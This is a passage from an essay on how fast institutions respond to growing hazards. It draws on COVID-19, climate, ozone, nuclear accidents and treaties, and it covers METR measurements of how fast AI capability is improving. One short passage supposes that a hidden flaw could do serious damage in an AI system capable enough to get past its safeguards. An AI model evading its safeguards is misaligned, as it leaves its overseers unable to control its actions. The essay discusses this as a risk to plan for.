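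The measure works badly for hazards that accumulate. If CO₂ emissions had stayed level after 1979, the formula would show no growth, even though the gas would have kept building up. In 1979 the air held about 57 parts per million more CO₂ than before industrialisation, and it now holds about 148 more. That excess has doubled about 1.4 times, while yearly emissions have doubled once.

When a hazard has a threshold, the danger can grow much more than the measured increase suggests. Chlorine in the stratosphere rose by only about half in the period shown, but it passed the level at which ozone over Antarctica collapses each spring.

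The formula can also exaggerate, because no hazard can keep doubling indefinitely. When 80 per cent of British men smoked, that share could not double. If we date the British delay over COVID-19 from the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January, it lasted 60 days, or 20 doublings. By the formula, a hundred infections would have become about 100 million, in a country of 67 million people. Growth usually slows well before it reaches its limit. The growth of British infections had probably begun to slow by mid-March. This is one reason why modellers estimated that the last week of delay roughly doubled deaths in England, although seven days of unchecked growth would have multiplied infections by five.

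Some harm also remains after the quantity has come down. The fall in infections that spring did not undo the deaths, and children who had lost IQ points to lead did not regain them when the lead was gone. For such harm, the total matters more than the final rate. Under steady exponential growth, half of that total occurs in the most recent doubling time. If an epidemic doubles every three days, the last three days of a delay can do as much harm as all the weeks before them.

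### Guessing at exponential growth

Most people badly underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. If the index kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, two-thirds of the subjects often gave less than a tenth of the right figure. Neither explaining exponential growth beforehand nor experience with growing quantities at work improved their estimates. Wagenaar and Han Timmers found in 1978 that showing people more data points did not help either, so more frequent monitoring may do little good if people still extend the figures by eye.

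In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people underestimated the growth of the same epidemic much less when told its doubling time than when told its daily percentage increase. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans tended to think the epidemic grew by a similar number of cases each day, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing.

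These experiments explain the public's reaction better than the government's. Ministers had epidemiologists who could do the arithmetic. The early estimates of the doubling time were too long because the data were poor, and better arithmetic would not have corrected them. But ministers also worried whether the public would accept restrictions, and voters who expected steady growth had little reason to accept them early.

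### Why a slow response needs a forecast

When a hazard is growing, a government that relies on the latest figures responds to a smaller hazard than the one it faces. Edward E. David, an electrical engineer who ran Exxon's research company, made this point about climate change in a speech to scientists in October 1982. He worried that the effects of CO₂ might come long after the emissions. When a feedback system has such a long delay, he said, "the system breaks down, unless there is anticipation built into the loop". James Hansen's *Exxon* (2026), a draft from the climate scientist's memoir, recounts the speech.

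When the water in an unfamiliar shower is cold, you turn the tap towards hot. Nothing happens for twenty seconds, so you turn it further, and then the water scalds you. You could avoid this by turning the tap a little and waiting. That works only because the water does not get colder while you wait, whereas a growing hazard gets worse.

Control theory gives an exact limit for a simple case. Suppose officials adjust their effort in proportion to the size of the hazard, but their figures are *L* out of date. If the hazard would otherwise double every *T*, they can bring it under control only when

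*L* < *T* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*T*

With a longer delay, no response, weak or strong, can control the hazard. A weak response lets it grow, while a strong one overshoots because officials keep up their efforts after the hazard has shrunk and ease off after it has returned. The swings get larger each time.

For COVID-19 the limit would be about 4.3 days. Pellis and colleagues found that restrictions usually took at least nine days to affect confirmed cases, during which cases could grow eightfold. Officials who adjusted restrictions based only on each day's count could not have controlled the epidemic. Real governments respond less mechanically, and they regained control largely by imposing restrictions strong enough for the growth they expected and keeping them on after cases began to fall. This is anticipation in David's sense, and it requires a forecast of how large the hazard will be when the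 response takes effect. The accuracy of that forecast is limited by the accuracy of the estimate of *T*.

Sometimes the delay is longest when the danger is greatest. In the 1980s Hansen's group calculated that the climate's response time rises with the square of its sensitivity to CO₂. The surface would take 14 years to reach about 63 per cent of its eventual warming if doubling CO₂ warms the Earth by 1.5°C, and 40 years if it warms the Earth by 2.5°C. Effects such as extra water vapour begin only once the surface has warmed, so a mild and a severe case look much alike at first. Someone who waited to see which case was real would find out late, and would wait longer if it was the severe one.

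David's understanding of the problem did not change what his company did. According to Hansen, the fossil fuel industry invested in fracking, and David later denied climate change.

### When waiting can work

Waiting for evidence works only if the response lag is shorter than the lead time, which is the time left to prevent the harm once the evidence is decisive. The lag lasts until the response is strong enough to prevent the harm, so a weak first rule does not end it.

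Nobody knows the lead time of a new hazard in advance, but we can assign probabilities to it. Suppose institutions take 18 months to respond, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the lead time is 24 months, a 30 per cent chance that it is 12 months, and a 20 per cent chance that there is none because the evidence becomes decisive only when it is too late.

| Lead time | Probability | 18-month lag | 9-month lag | 18-month lag, evidence 8 months sooner |
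|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 50% | In time | In time | In time |
| 12 months | 30% | Too late | In time | In time |
| None | 20% | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| **Chance that waiting works** | | **50%** | **80%** | **80%** |

Halving the lag to 9 months is enough in the middle case. So is getting the evidence 8 months sooner, which increases the warning from 12 months to 20. In the last 20 per cent, even both together would fail, because they would give 8 months of warning against a 9-month lag. Only acting before the evidence is decisive works there.

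The lead time depends on how fast the hazard grows. Suppose prevention stops working once the hazard has doubled six times since the evidence became decisive, making it 64 times as large. Six doublings take 18 days at the pace of COVID-19, 24 months if the hazard doubles every four months, and almost three centuries at the pace of fossil CO₂ emissions since 1979.

This also limits what better detection can achieve. Recognising a hazard at half the size gains only one doubling time, which was three days for COVID-19. To gain eight months on a hazard that doubles every four months, researchers would have to recognise it at a quarter of the size, when the signs are presumably much fainter. By contrast, cutting nine months from the response lag gains nine months however fast the hazard grows.

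### How fast AI is improving

The best-known growth rate for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long a model can work alone, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

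METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon has since risen faster. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the update.

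At seven months per doubling, an 18-month lag would let the time horizon grow about sixfold. At four months, it would grow about 23-fold, close to the growth of COVID-19 over a fortnight. A ten-year lag, about what Britain and the United States took over cigarettes, would allow 30 doublings at the four-month rate, or a factor of a billion. That figure shows how little a four-month doubling time resembles the pace of the hazards that existing institutions are used to, but it isn't a forecast.

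The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as assumed, every model's horizon doubles and the pace of growth stays the same. An error that affects only the hardest tasks would be more serious for the doubling time. METR (2026) reports that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest.

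Equal multiples of a model's time horizon also don't always reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model could therefore improve its horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this unevenness matters more for older models than for current ones.

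A bigger doubt is that the tests may not resemble ordinary work. Their tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers a computer can check. In METR's update, models also had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models against checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. If a gap of that size stayed constant, it would only delay the same growth by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But the paper also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's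 internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the lead time would be considerably longer.

### Evidence that the pace is increasing

The doubling time may itself be falling. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

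METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

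Suppose that prevention stops working after a fixed amount of progress, which would have taken 24 months at the old pace. At 1.1 times that pace it would take 22 months, so a response with an 18-month lag would still be in time. At 1.4 times it would take 17 months, and at 1.9 times less than 13. The same response would therefore be too late across most of the range.

If AI keeps speeding up its own development, even these figures are too generous. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in what each researcher gets done, because progress also depends on computing power and good ideas become harder to find. Cotra's rough estimate is that it takes a tenfold increase, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report. As models improve, researchers' output could increase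 further and shorten each doubling. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, starting from four months, six of them would take less than 19 months instead of 24.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, calls the most dramatic extrapolation naive. METR reports that steady exponential growth fitted the time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than faster-than-exponential growth did. But those years came before AI contributed much to the research, so they are weak evidence about what happens now.

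### Capability and hazard

All of these figures measure what AI systems can do, not how dangerous they are. The danger also depends on whether a system pursues what its users intend, who can use it, and what it can access. A very capable system that reliably did what people wanted could pose less risk than a weaker one that did not. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's warning threshold for automated research.

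A 23-fold rise in time horizon over 18 months need not mean a 23-fold rise in danger. The danger could fall if alignment methods improved quickly enough, or it could rise faster than capability. A hidden flaw may do little damage in a system that cannot get past its safeguards but a great deal in a slightly more capable one, much as half a doubling of chlorine was enough to open the ozone hole.

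## Do disasters bring action faster than accumulating evidence?

Governments adopted two binding treaties within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, but took seven years after the first IPCC report on climate change to agree on binding limits on emissions. Comparisons like this can exaggerate how much faster disasters bring action, because they measure the delay from the disaster, when somebody had often found evidence of the danger years earlier. Many disasters also lead to little change.

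### Three theories of sudden change

The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that policymaking consists of three separate "streams": the problems competing for attention, the proposals specialists are working on, and the political conditions that make officials willing to act. Major change happens when the three meet in a short "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that attention can shift suddenly, while a workable proposal takes a long time to develop. Most windows therefore close before anyone can use them. If Kingdon is right, a disaster shortens the delay only where somebody has already prepared a response that officials are willing to adopt.

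Thomas Birkland defined a potential *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that affects a particular place or group and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to a major law the next year, with American school shootings, which attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws. Birkland's theory predicts a longer delay for diseases and pollution, which people usually notice through slowly worsening statistics.

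Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policies barely change for years and then change a great deal. Governments can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most to small groups of specialists and interested parties, who tend to resist large changes. When an issue attracts wider attention, newcomers can overwhelm these groups. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare this to slowly dropping sand onto a pile, which can cause a landslide without any large blow. A disaster can set off a change, but so can many minor events.

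US federal spending fits this pattern. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) examined yearly changes in each category of spending from 1947 to 2003 and found many tiny changes and some enormous ones, but fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce. This shows that budgets move in jumps, but not what causes them. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that resistance to change increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A disaster should therefore affect speeches and hearings sooner than laws and budgets.

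### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and part of the reactor core melted. The radiation released was too small to cause measurable harm, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body before the end of the year. No new treaty followed. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) points out that companies had already cancelled many planned plants before the accident, which is often blamed for ending the construction of new American reactors.

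The Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. About 30 people died within three months, and WHO later estimated about 9,000 further deaths from cancer, though other researchers dispute this figure. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, adopted two conventions. One requires countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other arranges emergency help. The agency could draft them quickly because it had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

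On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific. AI Impacts cites an estimate of 130 eventual deaths from cancer, too few to detect in health statistics. IAEA members agreed on a non-binding action plan that September.

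The international responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima thus took about five and six months respectively. The response to Chernobyl was stronger, but its conventions covered what to do after an accident, not how to prevent one. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, eight years after the explosion, and it left most detailed standards to each country. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending that treaty to make countries upgrade older reactors, but in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

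All three accidents also had warning signs. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that this could lead to a serious accident. In 1983, tests at a Soviet plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The reactors at Chernobyl had the same flaw. In 2008, engineers at the company that ran Fukushima calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the 5.7 metres the plant was designed to withstand. Managers regarded the figure as hypothetical and asked for more study.

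These warnings stand out more in hindsight, and the tsunami estimate was probably not decisive evidence. But people had between eighteen months and three years to act on the warnings before the accidents. Measuring the lag from the accident leaves out this period, when prevention was still possible.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Comparisons of past crises suggest that a disaster is most likely to lead to an international agreement when an existing body has the expertise and standing to bring governments together, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are compatible, and a remedy is ready to adopt.

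| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little |
| Compatible interests | Hardly tested | Yes | For voluntary measures only |
| Remedy ready | For American regulators | Yes | Partly |
| International result | No treaty | Two conventions | Non-binding plan |

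The IAEA existed at the time of all three accidents, so it cannot explain why only one led quickly to treaties. It may still have been necessary, because the Soviet Union was already a member, and creating a new forum that both sides in the Cold War trusted would have taken time in 1986. Harm across borders is the explanation that best fits the results. Sweden had an obvious interest in requiring the Soviet Union to report any future accident, but little reason to demand a treaty after the accident in Pennsylvania.

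Three accidents are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and it is hard to judge whether governments' interests were compatible without looking at what they agreed to. A simpler explanation for the weak response to Fukushima is that the earlier treaties had already dealt with the easiest problems. Not all five conditions are necessary either, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole.

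### Extreme weather and climate policy

Floods, fires and heatwaves give researchers many more cases to study. Climate change makes some of these events more likely, but it is seldom the only cause, so people can experience a disaster without connecting it to greenhouse gases. In 2019, Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on whether weather affects people's opinions about climate change. They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect.

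Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin compared Americans' survey answers with the local temperature in the preceding week. For every 3.1°F (1.7°C) above normal, people were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming, and the effect soon faded. David Konisky and colleagues found in 2016 that Americans who had recently experienced extreme weather were modestly more concerned about climate change, but that events further in the past had no such effect.

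Votes are better evidence than surveys because they can change the law. In 2020 Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger used the timing of Californian wildfires to estimate the fires' effect on votes for costly environmental measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, but hardly at all beyond 15 kilometres. The increase was mainly in Democratic areas and close to zero in Republican ones. In Switzerland, Leonardo Baccini and Lucas Leemann found that floods could increase the share of votes for climate measures in referendums by as much as 20 per cent.

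Five points could decide a close vote, but few voters live within 5 kilometres of a fire. The difference between Democratic and Republican areas suggests that a disaster mainly influences people who already accept the explanation for it. If so, the effect of the next fire depends on the slow work of persuading people about the science. The evidence on national policy is weaker still. AI Impacts describes the effect of extreme weather on policy as "even less clear" than its effect on opinion.

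### Which disasters officials learn from

A new law after a disaster does not show that anybody learned from it. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* describes five common outcomes. Officials may change policy without an investigation, carry out a superficial one, make changes unrelated to an investigation's findings, or investigate carefully and then do nothing. The fifth outcome is the only one in which a careful investigation leads to the changes it supports. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, for example, investigators' findings led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely and try to prevent foam from damaging the wings. By contrast, Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 without any real analysis of what had gone wrong.

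Earthquakes seem to prompt more learning than hurricanes. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster*, analysed *New York Times* stories from 1990 to 2002:

| | Earthquakes | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 345 | 376 |
| Published when no current event was in the news | 210 | 13 |
| Share of stories during an event that discussed reducing future damage | 16% | 4% |
| Share of all stories that discussed the science | 16% | 6% |

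The likely reason is that seismologists and engineers keep discussing earthquakes between disasters, with support from a federal research programme that Congress created in 1977. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a similar contrast in testimony to Congress. Witnesses on earthquakes talked mainly about that programme when there had been no recent earthquake, while witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief whether or not a storm had just struck. But newspaper stories and testimony are only indirect signs of learning, and even the earthquake specialists had limited success, as Birkland found little state planning for earthquakes outside California.

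### Remedies for the most visible harm

A disaster can focus the response on the harm people have just seen rather than on a larger one. The deaths at the Bayway plant in 1924, for instance, led to safer handling of leaded petrol but to little action on lead in exhaust.

In 2003, after the September 11 attacks, the US government moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that nothing about the attacks justified the move, since emergency services had responded fairly well under terrible conditions and the bigger failures had been in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. FEMA paid less attention to natural hazards, and its response when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005 was widely seen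 as a failure. The reorganisation was only part of the cause. FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks, city officials failed to carry out their own emergency plan, and Birkland accepts that the storm might have overwhelmed even a better agency.

Germany's response to Fukushima may also have increased another risk. German reactors faced no comparable danger from tsunamis, but the government closed eight of them in 2011 and the last three in 2023. It already had a plan, because an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues later estimated that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution caused hundreds of deaths a year. If they are right, the closures soon killed more people than the estimated 130 who will die of cancer caused by the accident.

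A disaster sometimes affects policy on a different technology. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Opposition to the crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Scientists also announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in that period, and it is hard to say how much either event contributed.

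### The warnings from SARS and Ebola

Attention can also fade before anyone pays for prevention, and the benefits of successful prevention are harder to see than those of relief. After 1988 the US government gave some money to reduce damage from future disasters, but only to states that had already had one. By mid-1996, this spending was less than 2 per cent of what the government had spent on relief, according to Birkland. Each dollar spent on such measures saved an estimated four dollars, according to a 2005 study.

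SARS, which killed more than 770 people worldwide, led governments to strengthen international rules on reporting diseases in 2005, but interest in coronaviruses declined after the outbreak ended. By 2016 Peter Hotez and colleagues in Texas had produced a possible SARS vaccine but could not find the money to test it in people. Nobody knows whether it would have protected against COVID-19, but the trials would have given researchers useful experience with a related virus.

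The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. WHO declared an emergency in August, more than four months after laboratories confirmed the outbreak. The United States then paid for disease surveillance in poorer countries, largely with one-off emergency funds. By early 2018 those funds were running out, and the US disease control agency was planning to scale back the work in 39 of 49 countries. An international panel set up by WHO and the World Bank warned of "a cycle of panic and neglect" in September 2019, about three months before COVID-19 appeared.

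These outbreaks did lead to some action. After Ebola, governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which began funding COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020. Taiwan prepared well for later outbreaks after SARS killed people there, as did South Korea after MERS. Most other rich countries had few deaths from either disease, which may be why they learned less.

The number of cases is also a poor guide to how much attention a disease receives. DeLeo and colleagues compared outbreaks with mentions of emerging diseases in Congress for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. An extra 685 SARS cases worldwide were associated with about 16 per cent more mentions, though that result was statistically weak, while eight extra human cases of avian flu were associated with about 32 per cent more. COVID-19 dominated Congress in 2020, but none of the eleven laws it passed between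 March and August aimed to prevent another pandemic. Most provided relief or made existing programmes more flexible. That is understandable in an emergency, but it postponed prevention until fewer people would be interested.

### Could the evidence have been enough?

People changed how they understood tobacco without a disaster like Chernobyl. Smoking killed people one at a time, usually decades after they started, and no single death revealed the danger to everybody. The British and American medical reports of the 1960s attracted great attention, but experts had planned them, unlike a disaster. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how, over five decades, people came to see tobacco as the cause of an epidemic rather than a popular product that created jobs and tax revenue.

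Experts also did much of the work on ozone, including the work behind the American spray-can ban and the Vienna Convention, before anyone reported the hole. The political scientist Peter Haas credited an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and have influence with governments. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) fits such networks into Kingdon's theory as the people who define the problem, and assigns the design of solutions and the political struggle to other groups. On this view, the ozone hole affected when governments acted more than what they did.

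The effect of a disaster is hard to separate from that of accumulating evidence. Suppose that a government acts when public pressure reaches 10 units, and that new evidence adds one unit a year. Without a disaster, it acts in year 10. A disaster that adds 4 units in year 7 raises the total to 11, so the government acts at once, three years early. People will credit the disaster, though evidence supplied 7 of the 11 units. If the same disaster happens in year 3, the total rises only to 7, so the government doesn't act until year 6. That is four years early, but few people will connect the decision with the disaster.

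This assumes that the extra pressure lasts. If it disappears within two years, the disaster in year 3 has no effect, while the one in year 7 still brings immediate action. SARS may have been an early disaster of this kind. Its effects lasted in Taiwan but largely faded in countries that had hardly suffered.

Expert networks have limits too. The IPCC is a large, well-organised network of climate scientists, but emissions have continued to rise. A disaster might have shortened the decade between decisive evidence on tobacco and the first binding rules, but smoking kills too slowly to cause one.

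## Do treaties and legal powers prepared in advance shorten the delay?

Guidelines written in advance let the International Atomic Energy Agency draft two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl explosion. Governments can also make binding preparations. A framework treaty sets up procedures and duties to cooperate, leaving binding limits to later agreements called protocols. Standing authority is an existing legal power that lets a body act on new evidence without a new law. Both have saved time, sometimes years, but they have helped much less where governments disagreed about who should bear the costs.

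### What the Vienna Convention required

Delegates from 36 countries adopted UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* on 22 March 1985. It obliged members to take "appropriate measures" against harm from activities that were changing the ozone layer or were likely to. Members therefore did not need proof before acting, but the convention named no measures, so a country could comply while doing very little. The more definite duties were to study ozone chemistry, the effects of ozone loss and possible substitutes for CFCs, to share the results, and to attend regular conferences.

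A resolution that diplomats adopted at the same meeting probably did more to speed up the response. They had tried to write a protocol on CFCs alongside the convention but had not finished it. In the resolution, they asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to convene a working group to continue the work, and urged governments to hold a workshop on future CFC production and the costs of controlling it. They also authorised a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987". Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that year, 30 months after the Vienna meeting.

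The convention itself took effect only in September 1988, a year after governments had signed the protocol it was meant to prepare for. The negotiators relied instead on the resolution, which gave them an organiser, a subject and a target date. Without it, they might still have returned to the subject once the ozone hole became known in May 1985, but they would first have had to agree on who should hold the talks and what they should cover.

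### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own limits

A treaty, and any later change to it, normally binds only the countries that accept it. Each government has to ratify the change, often with its parliament's consent, which can take years. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties change the controls on chemicals it already covers without ratification. A country proposes an *adjustment*, such as an earlier deadline, at least six months before a meeting of the parties. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided that it includes most of the richer countries voting and most of the poorer ones. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

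The parties to the Montreal Protocol have always reached consensus, so no country has yet had to obey an adjustment it voted against. But a government that blocks consensus knows it could be outvoted. In *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, Gallagher (1992) counts decisions without unanimity among the treaty's innovations.

Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which countries must ratify. At each of four meetings in the 1990s, the parties agreed on both adjustments and an amendment, so it is easy to compare how long each took to enter into force.

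| Meeting | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | August 1992 | 17 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | June 1994 | 9 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | November 1999 | 17 months |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | February 2002 | 19 months |

The same governments made both kinds of decision at the same meetings, so differences in political will can't easily explain the gap. The advantage is also larger than the table shows, because an amendment binds only the countries that have ratified it, and many took several more years to do so.

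The protocol also requires the parties to review its limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from panels of experts. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third the available substitutes and their costs. The first reports were ready before the London meeting, where governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries. Governments needed the reports because, as Gallagher points out, the original limits had not yet halted the loss of ozone. Without the review and the adjustment procedure, the weak limits of 1987 might have lasted much longer.

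### The same design for acid rain and climate

The ozone negotiators had a model in the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which European countries, the United States and Canada adopted mainly because of acid rain. It set no limits, but its members used a shared network of monitoring stations to trace how much of each country's pollution came from its neighbours. West Germany opposed strict controls until 1982, when reports of dying forests at home changed its position. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. Later protocols covered nitrogen oxides and other pollutants, and the 1998 Aarhus Protocol on heavy metals included the phase-out of leaded petrol.

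| Framework treaty | First protocol with binding limits | Time to agree it | Time until it was in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, November 1979 | Sulphur, July 1985 | 5 years 8 months | 7 years 10 months |
| Ozone, March 1985 | CFCs and halons, September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Climate, May 1992 | Greenhouse gases, December 1997 | 5 years 7 months | 12 years 9 months |

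The countries in the sulphur protocol together cut their emissions by more than half by 1993, but it is doubtful that the protocol caused this. In 2005 Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that ratified it with others and found no effect that they could attribute to the agreement. Countries seem to have joined when they already expected to make the cuts. The same problem makes it hard to credit the Vienna Convention with the speed of the ozone talks, since governments may agree to a mandate because they are already close to acting.

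The 1992 climate convention closely resembled the Vienna Convention. Members of the climate convention had duties to report and cooperate, they met every year, and the IPCC supplied expert assessments. In Berlin in 1995 they agreed on a mandate to negotiate emissions limits by 1997, and they met that deadline in Kyoto. The mandate also ruled out new commitments for developing countries, which was one of the two things the US Senate objected to when it voted 95 to 0 in 1997. The mandate saved the negotiators time, but it also fixed in advance a term that made American ratification almost impossible.

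The climate convention also has no equivalent of the adjustment procedure. Its members never agreed on a voting rule, so most decisions require consensus. In December 2012 they agreed on new limits under the Kyoto Protocol for 2013 to 2020, in an amendment that 144 countries had to accept before it could take effect. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

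The American political scientist David Victor argued in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that diplomats had misapplied the ozone model to climate change by copying its global negotiations and its binding targets and timetables. A government could control CFCs by dealing with a few producers, but its CO₂ emissions depend on economic growth and fuel prices, so a cautious government will promise only what it expects to achieve anyway. Victor preferred talks among a few large emitters, who would trade promises about policies rather than total emissions and let other countries join later. In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Victor and the legal scholar Charles Sabel added that many people had also misunderstood the ozone treaty itself. They attributed much of its success to committees in which engineers from companies and governments worked out how to replace CFCs in one use after another, with exemptions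 where no substitute was ready.

Victor is persuasive about why binding targets tend to be weak, but it is less clear that smaller talks would have worked much better. The Major Economies Forum, which brought together 17 of the largest emitters from 2009, produced no binding limits either. Countries in a small group can still be tempted to leave the cuts to others, though a few large ones can more easily make their promises depend on one another.

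### "Will endanger"

In 1925 the US Surgeon General told the conference on leaded petrol that no federal law let him act even if the fuel proved harmful. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency was still slow to use this power. It issued its limits on lead in late 1973, only after an environmental group sued and a court gave it 30 days to decide.

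Ethyl and other manufacturers then challenged the limits, arguing that "will endanger" required proof that lead from cars had harmed people. The EPA could not easily prove this because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint. In early 1975 two of three judges on a federal appeals court agreed with the companies. In March 1976 the full court reversed that ruling, five to four, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*.

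Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reasoned that to endanger people means to threaten them with harm, so a danger can exist before anyone is hurt. He wrote, "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." The agency could draw conclusions from incomplete data and suspected relationships, but it had to explain them and could not rely on guesses. The worse the harm would be, the less likely it had to be to justify action. By the same logic, President Ford could justify preparing for swine flu in 1976 without thinking a pandemic likely.

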